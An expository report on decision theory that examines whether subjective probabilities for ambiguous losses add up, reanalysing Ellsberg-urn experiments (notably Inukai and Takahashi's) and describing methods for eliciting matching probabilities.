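# Testing Whether Subjective Probabilities for Ambiguous Losses Are Additive

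## What it means for probabilities of ambiguous losses to add up

A subjective probability is a number that represents how likely a person thinks an event is. Decision theorists usually infer it from the person's choices instead of asking for it. Someone who would rather win €100 if it rains tomorrow than if a coin lands heads treats rain as more likely than heads, and someone who would rather lose €100 on rain than on heads treats rain as less likely. If a person's choices are consistent, these numbers behave like ordinary probabilities, so the numbers for rain and no rain add up to 1.

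Since the 1960s, experimenters have recorded choices that are inconsistent with additive probabilities, mostly when people did not know the chances and could win prizes. Losses have been studied less, though people buy insurance against floods and lawsuits whose chances nobody can state exactly. Results for gains cannot be applied to losses simply by changing the sign of the money.

### Ellsberg's urn

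The standard example comes from the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or green in a proportion that the person choosing does not know. Someone draws one ball. The chance of red is 1/3, so a bet on red involves *risk*, meaning uncertainty with known probabilities. The chance of blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3, so a bet on blue involves *ambiguity*, meaning uncertainty about an event whose probability the person does not know. Combining events can create or remove ambiguity. The chance of "blue or green" is 2/3, although the chance of each colour alone is unknown, while the chance of "red or green" could be anything from 1/3 to 1. In a gain version of the bet, the person receives €100 if the named event happens; in a loss version, the person pays €100.

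With gains, many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, but prefer a bet on "blue or green" to a bet on "red or green". Both times they choose the bet with the known chance. If these choices reflected probabilities, the first would mean that P(red) is greater than P(blue). The second would mean that P(blue) + P(green) is greater than P(red) + P(green), and subtracting P(green) from both sides makes P(blue) greater than P(red). No set of probabilities satisfies both inequalities. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) concluded that there is "no way to infer meaningful probabilities for events" from such choices, even roughly, and he held that many reasonable people choose this way deliberately.

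In *Recent Developments in Modeling Preferences*, their survey of the first three decades of this research, Camerer and Weber (1992) attribute ambiguity to relevant information that a person lacks but somebody could have. This description fits share prices and next winter's rainfall as well as urns.

### Additivity, and why Savage's theory needs it

The step that produced the contradiction was the replacement of P(blue or green) by P(blue) + P(green). This is additivity: for any two events E and F that cannot both happen,

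P(E or F) = P(E) + P(F).

Since it is certain that either E or its opposite happens, an event and its complement must then sum to 1.

Subjective probabilities are additive in subjective expected utility theory, which the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954 and most economists took as the standard of rational choice. Under this theory, a person values a bet by weighting the utility of each outcome by its subjective probability. Savage derived these probabilities from axioms about preferences, and Camerer and Weber point out that two of the axioms together imply additivity.

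One axiom, usually called comparative probability, requires that a person who would rather bet on E than on F for one prize would also do so for any other prize, which makes "more likely than" a well-defined relation. The other is the sure-thing principle. If two options have the same result in some event, changing that shared result in both must not change the person's ranking of them. In the urn, a bet on red and a bet on blue both pay nothing if the ball is green. If both instead pay €100 on green, they become bets on "red or green" and "blue or green". Under the sure-thing principle, anyone who preferred red to blue must prefer "red or green" to "blue or green". Green contributes the same amount whichever colour it is combined with, which is additivity expressed as an ordering rather than in numbers. To get a unique set of numbers from the ordering, Savage also had to assume that events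 can be divided ever more finely. Karni, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2022) describe this technical requirement alongside the axioms in *David Schmeidler’s contributions to decision theory*.

The same argument applies when a person must pay €100 instead of winning it, and the axioms give the same probability of blue in both cases.

Mark Machina and David Schmeidler showed in the 1990s that a person can hold additive probabilities and still evaluate known risks by a rule other than expected utility, a combination known as probabilistic sophistication. So an unusual attitude to known risks does not explain why the numbers inferred from someone's choices fail to add up.

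### Event weights and matching probabilities

According to Karni and colleagues, Schmeidler started from two coins, one that has landed heads and tails about equally often over many tosses and one that has never been tossed. A sensible person may judge heads and tails equally likely for each coin, but would still trust that judgement more for the tested coin. Savage's theory cannot represent this difference in trust, because it assigns a probability of 1/2 in both cases.

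Schmeidler (1989) accommodated this by letting the probabilities be non-additive, and Gilboa (1987), in *Expected utility with purely subjective non-additive probabilities*, reached a similar theory in Savage's framework, without assuming any known probabilities. Both theories use an *event weight*, also called a capacity, which is the weight an event receives in a choice. An impossible event has weight 0, a certain one has weight 1, and an event never has less weight than a smaller event contained in it. These are the only requirements, so the weights of separate events need not add up. For the untested coin, a person might give heads 0.4 and tails 0.4, although "heads or tails" has weight 1. Camerer and Weber take the missing 0.2 as an indication of how far the person trusts the evidence. In Gilboa's more extreme example, an urn holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion, and each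 colour gets weight 0 while the two together get 1.

Event weights are theoretical, but an experimenter can observe a *matching probability*, the known probability at which a person is indifferent between a loss with that probability and the same loss depending on an ambiguous event. If someone is indifferent between losing €300 if the ball is blue and losing €300 with a known probability of 0.40, her matching probability for blue is 0.40, written m⁻(blue) = 0.40. The superscript is minus for losses and plus for gains. The experimenter finds the matching probability by varying the known probability until the person is indifferent.

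The device is useful because the money drops out. Set the utility of losing nothing at 0 and write U for the utility of losing €300. A person who follows Savage's theory is indifferent when

P(blue) × U = m⁻(blue) × U,

hence when m⁻(blue) = P(blue). How much she minds losing €300 makes no difference, since the same loss stands on both sides. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu (2018), in *Zooming in on Ambiguity Attitudes*, extend the point to any rule for evaluating known risks, so long as the person has probabilities at all. For such a person, matching probabilities must be additive. For everyone else they still exist, as numbers between 0 and 1, and one can check whether they add up without knowing what the person believes. Somebody who is convinced that the urn holds hardly any blue balls will have a low matching probability for blue and, if her choices are additive, a correspondingly high one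 for "red or green".

### Two ways of adding, two possible answers

Matching probabilities are *subadditive* when those of the parts sum to more than that of the whole, and *superadditive* when they sum to less. An event and its complement together are certain, so additivity requires their matching probabilities to sum to 1. Values of 0.6 and 0.5 are therefore subadditive, and values of 0.5 and 0.4 are superadditive. For two small events, the experimenter compares the sum with the matching probability of their union, which also has to be measured. If losing on E matches a known probability of 0.10, losing on F also matches 0.10, and losing on "E or F" matches 0.15, the person is subadditive for these events.

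A complement sum of exactly 1 is not enough to show that probabilities are additive. Suppose an urn holds balls of ten colours in unknown proportions, and a person considers all ten colours equally likely. She loses €300 if the colour drawn is on a given list, and her matching probabilities are as follows.

| Colours on the list | Her belief | Her matching probability |
|---|---|---|
| one | 0.10 | 0.18 |
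| two | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| eight | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| nine | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| all ten | 1 | 1 |

Her probabilities for complementary events add up to 1 (0.18 + 0.82 and 0.26 + 0.74), but her probabilities for small events do not add up. Two single colours sum to 0.36, although she gives the pair only 0.26, and all ten taken singly would sum to 1.80. She treats events of different likelihood too much alike, a tendency called *likelihood insensitivity*. Because she overweights unlikely events by as much as she underweights likely ones, the errors cancel when an event is added to its complement. The same distortion appears near certainty, where removing one colour from the full list lowers her probability by 0.18, compared with 0.08 for removing one from a list of two.

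The failure could cost her money. If she values a known risk at its average cost, she would pay up to €54 to insure against losing on one colour and up to €108 for separate policies on two colours, but only up to €78 for a single policy covering both. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu mention that a seller could exploit this by splitting one insurance contract into several.

The two comparisons can give opposite results. If every figure in the table except that for the certain event were 0.08 lower, complements would sum to 0.84, which is superadditive. Two single colours would sum to 0.20, against 0.18 for the pair, which is still subadditive. A statement that someone's probabilities for losses are subadditive is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the events.

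These numbers are invented, but their pattern resembles the results of two experiments on stock indices in *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses* (Baillon and Bleichrodt, 2015). People in those experiments disliked ambiguity about unlikely losses and sought it for likely ones.

### A conflict of names

Part of the experimental literature swaps the terms "subadditive" and "superadditive". In *Decision under ambiguity*, Inukai and Takahashi (2009) gave students Ellsberg's urn problem with gains and with losses. They call probabilities "subadditive" when people betting for a prize prefer red to blue but "blue or green" to "red or green". For people who choose this way, the separate weights of blue and green add up to less than the weight of "blue or green", which is superadditivity in the mathematics of event weights.

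Inukai and Takahashi cite Camerer and Weber (1992) for the term "subadditive", and Camerer and Weber do use it. Their example has two mutually exclusive events with weights 0.2 and 0.3, whose union has weight 1. They write that "Weighting outcomes by subadditive probabilities expresses the same kind of pessimism" as going by the worst of several possible probabilities. They use the word again in their pages on financial markets, when discussing traders so unsure of an asset's value that they will neither buy it nor sell it short, so it is not a slip. Yet they also call the weights in the example "convex", and in mathematics a convex event weight is superadditive.

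"Sub" refers to the sum in the survey's usage, because the sum is below 1, and to the whole in the mathematical usage, because the whole is below the sum of its parts. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu use the mathematical sense, and from here on this report uses the terms only in that sense.

| Parts compared with the whole | Complement sum | Mathematical name | Name in Inukai and Takahashi |
|---|---|---|---|
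| parts sum to more | above 1 | subadditive | superadditive |
| parts sum to the same | exactly 1 | additive | additive |
| parts sum to less | below 1 | superadditive | subadditive |

The translation matters most for losses. Inukai and Takahashi report that probabilities for losses were "not subadditive", meaning that the parts did not sum to less than the whole. A reader using the mathematical definition would instead take this as evidence that the parts did not sum to more than the whole.

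### Why the same caution pushes gains down and losses up

Suppose a cautious person is offered a prize if a ball drawn from the 90-ball urn is blue. She worries that there may be few blue balls, so she treats the bet like a known chance of, say, 0.25. If she instead faces a loss when the ball is blue, she worries that there may be many, and treats it like a known chance of 0.40. Her information and temperament are the same in both cases, but overestimating the number of blue balls would hurt her in the first and underestimating it would hurt her in the second.

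The same happens with every ambiguous event, including "red or green", the complement of blue. Her probabilities for "red or green" might be 0.60 with a prize and 0.75 with a loss. Her complement sum is then 0.85 for gains and 1.15 for losses. Ambiguity aversion, the preference for known over unknown probabilities, makes her probabilities superadditive for gains and subadditive for losses.

Drawing either blue or green has a known chance of 2/3, but if she treats the two colours alike, their separate probabilities sum to 0.50 for gains and 0.80 for losses. When she considers a loss on blue, she guards against the urn holding many blue balls, and when she considers a loss on green, she guards against it holding many green ones. The same urn cannot hold unusually many of both. If she would lose on either colour, each missing blue ball is replaced by a green one, so the ambiguity cancels and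 her chance of losing is 2/3.

This reversal contradicts the simple idea that people lower the probability of any event they know little about. William Fellner proposed a model of that kind in 1961. Camerer and Weber object that it would make ambiguous losses attractive, because if people gave blue a probability below 1/3 for gains and losses alike, they would rather risk losing on blue than on red. A person who likes ambiguity shows the opposite pattern, with a complement sum above 1 for gains and below 1 for losses.

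Because it can matter this much whether money is gained or lost, Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu call a person neutral towards ambiguity only if her matching probabilities add up for both gains and losses and are the same for both. For example, a person might have matching probabilities for blue and its complement of 0.25 and 0.75 when there is a prize, and 0.40 and 0.60 when there is a loss. Each pair adds up to exactly 1, but no single probability of blue accounts for her choices.

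## The two-question urn test with losses

An experimenter can look for non-additive probabilities by asking Ellsberg's two questions and checking whether the answers contradict each other, without measuring any matching probabilities. Inukai and Takahashi did this with 122 university students, for losses as well as gains. The results differed clearly between gains and losses, but we can infer less about additivity from them than the paper's conclusions suggest.

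### Six versions of one problem

The students imagined a draw from Ellsberg's urn. In the small-loss condition they chose between two options:

- A: lose ¥1,000 if the ball is red
- B: lose ¥1,000 if the ball is blue

They then chose between two more:

- C: lose ¥1,000 if the ball is red or green
- D: lose ¥1,000 if the ball is blue or green

Options A and D have known chances of 1/3 and 2/3, while B and C are ambiguous. The six conditions combined three amounts, ¥1,000 (about $10 at the time), ¥10,000 and ¥100,000, with either "lose" or "receive". Participants neither paid nor received real money because, the authors note, it is difficult to make people in an experiment pay real losses.

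The published percentages are multiples of one sixtieth, or of one sixty-first for the large gain, so only about half of the students can have answered each condition. Inukai and Takahashi do not describe how they assigned students to conditions. The three sets of loss results may well come from the same sixty people. If so, three similar tables are weaker evidence than three separate experiments would be.

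### What each pair of answers implies

A student who would rather lose on red than on blue treats a loss on blue as more likely than 1/3, so m⁻(blue) is above 1/3. If she would also rather lose on "blue or green" than on "red or green", then m⁻(red or green) is above 2/3. Blue and "red or green" are complements, so their complement sum is above 1. The same reasoning applies to the other pairs of answers.

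| Answers about losses | m⁻(blue) | m⁻(red or green) | Complement sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with D | above 1/3 | above 2/3 | above 1 |
| B with C | below 1/3 | below 2/3 | below 1 |
| A with C | above 1/3 | below 2/3 | could be 1 |
| B with D | below 1/3 | above 2/3 | could be 1 |

With gains, every inequality reverses, because someone who prefers to win on red treats blue as having a probability below 1/3. Choosing A and D then implies a sum below 1, and choosing B and C implies a sum above 1.

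Answering A with D or B with C contradicts additivity. The other two pairs are compatible with additivity but do not confirm it. For a student who answers A with C, m⁻(blue) lies between 1/3 and 2/3 because blue is part of "blue or green", and m⁻(red or green) lies in the same range because "red or green" contains red. Values of 0.40 and 0.60 would be additive, but values of 0.60 and 0.60, which add up to 1.20, would lead to the same two choices.

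### The answers

The table gives the percentage of students who chose each pair. The "Fits additivity" column is calculated by adding the published shares for A with C and B with D.

| Condition | A with D | B with C | A with C | B with D | Fits additivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of ¥1,000 | 53.3 | 11.7 | 16.7 | 18.3 | 35.0 |
| Gain of ¥10,000 | 53.3 | 13.3 | 18.3 | 15.0 | 33.3 |
| Gain of ¥100,000 | 54.1 | 9.8 | 21.3 | 13.1 | 34.4 |
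| Loss of ¥1,000 | 30.0 | 21.7 | 35.0 | 13.3 | 48.3 |
| Loss of ¥10,000 | 33.3 | 11.7 | 43.3 | 11.7 | 55.0 |
| Loss of ¥100,000 | 28.3 | 13.3 | 43.3 | 15.0 | 58.3 |

With gains, just over half of the students chose the known chance both times, as Ellsberg had expected. Camerer and Weber remark in passing that this pattern is also common for losses, but here it was the second most common, after A with C, at every size of loss. The amount made little difference, even though the largest was a hundred times the smallest.

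Almost all of the difference between gains and losses comes from the question about two colours, in which 67 to 72 per cent of students chose D for gains but only 43 to 45 per cent did for losses. In the other question, the share choosing A was similar for losses (65 to 77 per cent) and gains (70 to 75 per cent).

Inukai and Takahashi conclude from the choices between A and B that the students were averse to ambiguity for losses too. The choices between C and D do not support this, since a small majority, 33 or 34 of about 60 students, preferred the ambiguous loss. Sixty tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time. The students therefore showed no detectable preference between the two-colour losses, although they had a definite one between the one-colour losses.

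### What the McNemar test compares

The researchers tested additivity with McNemar's test, which is designed for pairs of yes-or-no answers from the same people. Its null hypothesis, as stated in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, is that the two overall shares are equal, which here are the share of students choosing A and the share choosing C. If all the students had additive probabilities, everyone who chose A would also choose C, and the shares would be the same apart from ties and mistakes.

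Students who answered A with C count towards both shares, and students who answered B with D count towards neither, so both groups drop out of the difference. Writing AD and BC for the numbers of students who gave the other two pairs, the statistic is

(AD − BC)² / (AD + BC).

For the medium loss, the percentages correspond to about 20 students against 7, which gives 13²/27 = 6.26. This exceeds 3.84, the usual threshold for significance at the 5 per cent level. The remaining 33 students do not affect the result. The same formula reproduces every statistic in the paper except the one for the small gain, where it gives 16.0 instead of the reported 16.7.

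| Condition | A with D against B with C, in people | Published statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of ¥1,000 | 32 against 7 | 16.7 | below 0.001 |
| Gain of ¥10,000 | 32 against 8 | 14.4 | below 0.001 |
| Gain of ¥100,000 | 33 against 6 | 18.7 | below 0.001 |
| Loss of ¥1,000 | 18 against 13 | 0.8 | 0.37 |
| Loss of ¥10,000 | 20 against 7 | 6.26 | 0.01 |
| Loss of ¥100,000 | 17 against 8 | 3.24 | 0.072 |

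The authors found that probabilities for losses were not superadditive, since few students answered B with C. The probabilities could still be additive or subadditive, so the result is compatible with the prediction that caution pushes complement sums for losses above 1. The medium loss gives this prediction some support, because students who violated additivity mostly did so in that direction. The large loss narrowly fails to give the same support. If one of the eight students who answered B with C had answered A with D, the statistic would have been 4.84, which is high enough.

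A non-significant result also doesn't show that probabilities are additive. For the small loss, 31 of the 60 students gave answers that no additive probability can produce, but they were split fairly evenly between the two directions, so the result was not significant.

Random error is another difficulty. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, study a similar comparison for known risks, where expected utility theory requires the same choice in two related questions. The test they call "weak" checks whether the same share of people make the corresponding choice in both questions, and they show that it can reject the theory for people who follow it but sometimes make mistakes. Their "strong" test checks only whether the majority choice is the same in both questions.

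The two tests give different results for the medium loss. About 77 per cent chose A and 55 per cent chose C. These shares differ significantly, but both are majorities, which is consistent with additivity if most people think blue is more likely than red. For gains, the majorities chose A and D, which contradicts additivity on both tests.

Errors could produce the discrepancy. A student who gives blue an additive probability of 0.40 lowers her chance of losing by about 0.07 when she chooses A over B, from 0.40 to 0.33, and by the same amount when she chooses C over D, from 0.67 to 0.60. If mistakes were equally frequent in the two questions, the shares would be equal. But if students find two-colour events harder to compare and so make more mistakes, the share choosing C will be closer to one half than the share choosing A, as it was here. The strong test also has a weakness in this case,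 because 33 out of 60 students is only a slim majority, and a majority made up of different people need not reflect the preferences of any one of them.

### Why so many students chose A and C

The most frequent pair for losses was A with C. Inukai and Takahashi describe the students' choices for the medium loss as "inconsistent in terms of ambiguity aversion", because the group avoided the ambiguous option in one question and favoured it in the other. They support this with the statistic of 6.26, although its calculation excludes the 26 students who chose A with C.

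An individual student can give these answers without being inconsistent. If she believes that blue has a probability of 0.40, Savage's theory requires her to prefer losing on red (0.33) to losing on blue, and losing on "red or green" (0.60) to losing on "blue or green" (0.67).

It is less clear why 35 to 43 per cent of students would expect more blue balls than red, since the description of the urn treats blue and green alike. Students with this belief who were offered a prize should also have chosen B with D, but only 13 to 18 per cent did. Some may have disliked ambiguity enough to choose A with D despite this belief, but then they must have disliked it more for gains than for losses.

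Suspicion is one possible source of such a belief. Charness, Karni and Levin (2012), in *Ambiguity Attitudes*, point out that people may fear a stacked urn when the experimenter decides which ambiguous colour they can bet on. In their experiments with prizes, 8 per cent of participants were ambiguity averse when they could choose the colour themselves, compared with about 24 per cent when the experimenters chose it. A student might suspect that the urn is full of blue balls because option B names blue. She will then choose A, and she will also choose C if she assumes the urn is the same in the second question. If she suspects that the urn has been restacked with green balls for the second question, she will choose D. Suspicion is less plausible in Inukai and Takahashi's experiment because the stakes were imaginary, so nobody would have profited from stacking the urn.

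A student can also answer A with C while believing that blue and green are equally likely. Suppose she thinks a loss on blue has a probability of 1/3 but treats it like a known chance of 0.40, and thinks a loss on "red or green" has a probability of 2/3 but treats it like a known chance of 0.60. She is averse to ambiguity about the less likely loss and seeks it about the more likely one, as likelihood insensitivity implies for losses. Her matching probabilities for these two events are the same as those of the student who believes blue has a probability of 0.40. They add up to 1, but her matching probabilities for blue and green add up to more than 2/3.

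Repeating the two questions with blue and green exchanged would separate these students. The student who gives blue a probability of 0.40 must give green a probability of about 0.27, so she would rather lose on green than on red, and rather lose on "blue or green" than on "red or blue". The student who treats the two colours alike would answer as before, avoiding the ambiguous option in the one-colour question and taking it in the two-colour question.

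Inukai and Takahashi did not ask about green in this way. Charness and colleagues did swap the colours in a simpler test with prizes. For several numbers of red slips, 132 people chose between red and blue, and later between red and green. The share of people with each attitude hardly changed between rounds, but 36 per cent of individuals either made choices that fitted no attitude or switched attitudes. Charness and colleagues warn that attributing an attitude to someone from one set of choices "might contain a large element of chance". The 36 per cent figure probably overstates the inconsistency a little, because someone who firmly believed that blue was more common than green would appear to seek ambiguity in one round and avoid it in the other.

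Some people may prefer a particular colour. Red is in both A and C, and blue is in both B and D, so a student who sticks with her colour will always give a pair that fits additivity. Camerer and Weber describe an experiment by Bernasconi and Loomes in which people could bet £10 on any of three colours, one of which had a known chance of 1/3. About 60 per cent of participants would not exchange a bet on an ambiguous colour for a £12 bet on another. When they could bet on two colours, most kept their original colour and added another. Those who had started with the unambiguous colour therefore usually ended up with an ambiguous pair, which looks like a change of attitude towards ambiguity. Sticking with red cannot fully explain the answers for losses, though, because it should have produced as many answers of A with C for gains, and the share for gains was half as large.

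### Comparing the answers with unrelated ones

If students' probabilities were additive, their first answer would determine their second. To help check how closely the two answers were connected, the table includes the shares expected if they were independent. For the medium loss, 76.7 per cent chose A and 45 per cent chose D, so the expected share choosing both is 0.767 × 0.45, or 34.5 per cent. The other expected shares are calculated from the published results in the same way.

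| Medium loss | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| A with D | 34.5 | 33.3 |
| B with C | 12.8 | 11.7 |
| A with C | 42.2 | 43.3 |
| B with D | 10.5 | 11.7 |

No share differs from its expected value by more than about one percentage point, or less than one student. Of the 46 students who chose A, 57 per cent then chose C, as did 50 per cent of the 14 who chose B. Under additivity, these figures would be 100 and 0 per cent.

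The same calculation for the small and large losses gives an expected share of 52 to 53 per cent for the two pairs that fit additivity. The observed shares were 48 per cent for small losses and 58 per cent for large ones, and with sixty students neither difference from the expected share can be distinguished from chance. These pairs rose from about a third of answers for gains to about half for losses, but most of that rise is expected when the share choosing D falls from about 70 to about 44 per cent. The rise is therefore poor evidence that students respected additivity more when they stood to lose.

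Answers to the two questions can be independent across the group even if no individual answered at random. For example, 33 students with firm additive beliefs and 27 with firm attitudes to ambiguity could have produced exactly the published figures for the medium loss. The benchmark shows only that the figures can also be explained without assuming that anyone connected the two questions.

### What two choices can establish

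A student who chooses A and D in the loss questions has a complement sum above 1, provided she has a strict preference in both questions and makes no mistake. The test did not allow for indifference. Someone who thinks blue, green and red are equally likely and does not mind ambiguity is indifferent in both questions, so she could give any of the four pairs of answers.

Many people may be indifferent between known and unknown chances of a loss. Camerer and Weber report an experiment by Cohen, Jaffray and Said, who compared a known chance of one half with an unknown chance and counted small differences in value as indifference. For losses, 42 per cent of participants were indifferent, 25 per cent were averse to ambiguity and 33 per cent preferred it. If 42 per cent of the Japanese students had also been indifferent and had picked at random, they would have added 10.5 percentage points to each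 of the four pairs of answers. This would account for nearly everyone who chose B with C or B with D for the medium loss, and for about a quarter of those who chose A with C. If they had instead taken whichever option came first on the page, they would all have chosen A with C. These figures are only an illustration, since the experiments used different urns and participants.

Hypothetical stakes are probably a smaller problem for losses than for gains. In experiments with known risks, using real instead of hypothetical money changed people's choices about gains but had little effect on their choices about losses. Hypothetical money could therefore have affected the comparison between gains and losses even if it didn't change the choices about losses.

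The two questions also don't measure how far a person departs from additivity. With losses, someone whose complement sum is 1.01 can give the same answers, A and D, as someone whose sum is 1.50. The size of the departure matters in experiments with prizes. Camerer and Weber report that 15 of the 19 people in a study by MacCrimmon and Larsson made Ellsberg's choices when the known chance of red was 1/3, but only six did when it was 1/4.

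In *How much ambiguity aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve (2012) varied the proportion of red cards in a deck from question to question, again with prizes, until they had found the chance of red at which each person was indifferent between options A and B, and the chance at which she was indifferent between C and D. Under Savage's theory the two chances are equal. If they are instead 0.20 and 0.30, she chooses A with C when the chance of red is 1/3, and so appears additive, but she chooses A with D when it is 1/4, which violates additivity. The standard questions would have missed this violation because they test only one proportion. Across the whole range, the rule that best described the participants was to treat the two unknown colours as equally likely, and ambiguity aversion was a secondary influence.

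With more choices per person, researchers can also distinguish small from large departures from additivity. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analysed an experiment in which 154 people repeatedly divided a budget among three assets. Each asset paid out in one of three states, and only one state had a known probability, 1/3, as in Ellsberg's urn. No participant's choices perfectly fitted expected utility with equal probabilities, and only 20 people's choices were perfectly consistent with maximising any utility function. Everyone would therefore have failed by the all-or-nothing standard of the two-question test. Dembo and colleagues instead measured how much of each budget a person's inconsistencies wasted. By this measure, a single set of additive probabilities fitted better for 45 per cent of participants, and a model that includes an attitude to ambiguity fitted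 better for 43 per cent.

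## Eliciting a matching probability for a loss

Ellsberg's two questions show only whether someone treats a loss on blue as more or less likely than 1/3. To measure how much more or less, an experimenter keeps the ambiguous loss fixed and varies the known probability until the person's preference switches.

### The procedure

First, the experimenter chooses an event, such as drawing a blue ball or getting more than 10 mm of rain on Saturday. Participants must be able to check whether it happened, and the experimenter must not be able to influence it. The event should also not affect the participant in any way other than through the experiment's payments. A farmer who needs rain may be less bothered by a €300 loss on a rainy day, so her answers would partly reflect how rain affects her harvest.

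Second, the experimenter uses the same loss, here €300, in every question. Third, she offers participants this loss at a range of known probabilities, for instance by drawing from an urn with 100 numbered balls. Finally, she looks for the probability at which each participant switches from one option to the other.

The table shows one person's answers about Ellsberg's 90-ball urn. In every row, the ambiguous option depends on whether a blue ball is drawn, and the first column gives the probability for the known option. The last column gives her answers when the €300 is a prize.

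| Known probability | Choice when €300 is a loss | Choice when €300 is a prize |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | known | ambiguous |
| 0.15 | known | ambiguous |
| 0.25 | known | ambiguous |
| 0.35 | known | known |
| 0.45 | ambiguous | known |
| 0.55 to 0.95 | ambiguous | known |

With a loss, a higher known probability makes the known option worse. She therefore chooses the known option when its probability is low and switches to the ambiguous option somewhere between 0.35 and 0.45. The usual estimate is the midpoint, so m⁻(blue) = 0.40. With a prize, she switches from the ambiguous option to the known one between 0.25 and 0.35, so m⁺(blue) = 0.30.

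Reusing a computer program written for prizes can easily introduce an error for losses, because each additional choice of the known option raises a person's matching probability for a loss but lowers it for a prize. In both columns, a person who chooses the known option more often is more averse to ambiguity.

The spacing of the rows limits precision. Here the true switching point could be up to 0.05 from the midpoint, so a complement sum based on two such lists could be wrong by up to 0.10 even if the person made no mistakes.

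### Why utility and risk weighting cancel

Under Savage's theory, the utility of the loss cancels because the same loss appears in both options. However, many people don't treat a known 0.40 probability of a loss as four times as bad as a 0.10 probability. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory allows for this by using a function w to convert each known probability into a decision weight. An ambiguous event E has an event weight W(E). The theory also assumes that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

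If U is again the value of losing €300, then at the switching point

W(E) × U = w(m) × U,

so W(E) = w(m). If w is continuous and strictly increasing, we can invert it:

m = w⁻¹(W(E)).

The matching probability is the known probability that has the same weight as the event. The experimenter can find it without knowing U or w.

Suppose that w(p) = p², so that the person underweights known probabilities of a loss. Her event weights are 0.16 for blue and 0.5625 for "red or green", which add up to about 0.72. Her matching probabilities are the square roots of these weights, 0.40 and 0.75, which add up to 1.15. The event weights look superadditive only because she underweights all probabilities, known or not. The matching probabilities compare the ambiguous losses with known risks, and they show that she is averse to ambiguity.

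Someone else with the same w might have additive beliefs of 0.40 and 0.60 and be neutral toward ambiguity. Her event weights would be 0.16 and 0.36, which sum to 0.52, but her matching probabilities would be 0.40 and 0.60.

The cancellation works only if both options involve the same loss and nothing else. If the possible loss were €300 in the ambiguous option and €250 in the known one, the experimenter would again need to know how much worse the larger loss felt.

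### Choice lists, bisection and question trees

A choice list presents all the rows together. Participants can see how the known option changes and can correct a slip, but they may also be drawn to the middle of the list. Showing the rows together can also distort choices when participants are paid for one randomly drawn row. Aoyama and Hanaki (2024), in *Experimental Evaluation of Random Incentive System under Ambiguity*, cite an experiment on known risks by Brown and Healy that found this distortion when participants saw an ordered list on one page, but not when they saw the rows one at a time in random order.

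Bisection needs fewer questions, because each answer halves the remaining range. For a loss, the next question lowers the known probability if the person chose the ambiguous option and raises it if they chose the known option. A person with a matching probability of 0.40 would answer as follows.

| Question | Known probability | Choice | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | ambiguous | 0 to 0.50 |
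| 2 | 0.25 | known | 0.25 to 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.375 | known | 0.375 to 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.4375 | ambiguous | 0.375 to 0.4375 |

Four answers narrow the range to about 0.06, whereas ten rows of the list left a range of 0.10. But if she chooses the known option by accident in the first question, no later answer can bring the estimate below 0.50.

Bisection can also reward dishonest answers if the experimenter randomly picks one of the questions the person saw and plays it out for real. If she answers honestly, her chances of losing in the four questions are 0.40, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.40, counting the ambiguous loss as 0.40, for an average of 0.36. If she pretends to prefer the ambiguous option in the second question, the program next offers her known probabilities of 0.125 and 0.1875. Accepting both lowers her average chance of losing to 0.28. The estimate of her matching probability then falls between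 0.1875 and 0.25, so she appears to seek ambiguity. With prizes, the same strategy raises the estimate, which also looks like ambiguity seeking.

The experimenter can prevent this by drawing the known probability used for payment from a list fixed in advance. The person's answers then determine only which option she gets at that probability, so she cannot improve the offers by misreporting.

A fixed question tree works like bisection, but the experimenter chooses the steps beforehand and need not halve the range each time. For example, everyone might start at 0.50. Those who choose the ambiguous loss move to 0.20, and those who then choose the known loss move to 0.35. Someone with a matching probability of 0.40 would end between 0.35 and 0.50. Trees suit surveys that have room for only a few questions per event, and the experimenter can put the finest steps where she expects most answers.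 They are vulnerable to early mistakes in the same way as bisection, and often leave wider ranges.

An experimenter can ask for the matching probability directly instead of offering choices, using a mechanism proposed by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. The participant states a number, and the experimenter then draws a probability at random. When the outcome is a loss, the participant gets the known risk if the drawn probability is below her number, and the ambiguous risk otherwise. If her true matching probability is 0.40 but she states 0.60, a draw of 0.50 leaves her with a known risk that she considers worse than the ambiguous one. Stating 0.40 avoids this. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in *Experimental Elicitation of Ambiguity Attitude Using the Random Incentive System*, note that participants probably find this mechanism harder to understand than a series of choices.

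### Why a price can give a different answer

Experimenters often elicit a *certainty equivalent* instead of a matching probability. A certainty equivalent is the sure amount of money that a person finds exactly as good or as bad as an uncertain option. To find it for a loss, the experimenter varies the size of a sure loss instead of a known probability.

With certainty equivalents, U and w do not cancel. Suppose the person with w(p) = p² places a value on a loss that is proportional to its size. She finds a loss of €300 on blue as bad as losing €48 for sure, and a loss of €300 on "red or green" as bad as losing €168.75. Dividing the sure losses by €300 gives 0.16 and 0.56, and an analyst who treated these as probabilities would wrongly conclude that she seeks ambiguity. Correcting the error requires further questions to estimate U and w. Researchers who have these estimates can also use certainty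 equivalents to separate beliefs from weighting.

Willingness to pay has another problem. Trautmann, Vieider and Wakker (2011), in *Preference Reversals for Ambiguity Aversion*, asked students to choose a colour and then one of two urns. One urn held 20 red and 20 black balls, and the other held 40 red and black balls in unknown proportion. Students won €50 if they drew their colour from their chosen urn. They also wrote down the most they would pay for a bet on each urn.

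Of 59 students, 22 chose the ambiguous urn. On average, these 22 would pay €9.50 for the ambiguous bet and €12.25 for the known one, which they had just turned down. Eleven of them gave a higher price for the known bet, nine gave equal prices and only two gave a higher price for the ambiguous bet. No student who chose the known urn gave a higher price for the ambiguous bet.

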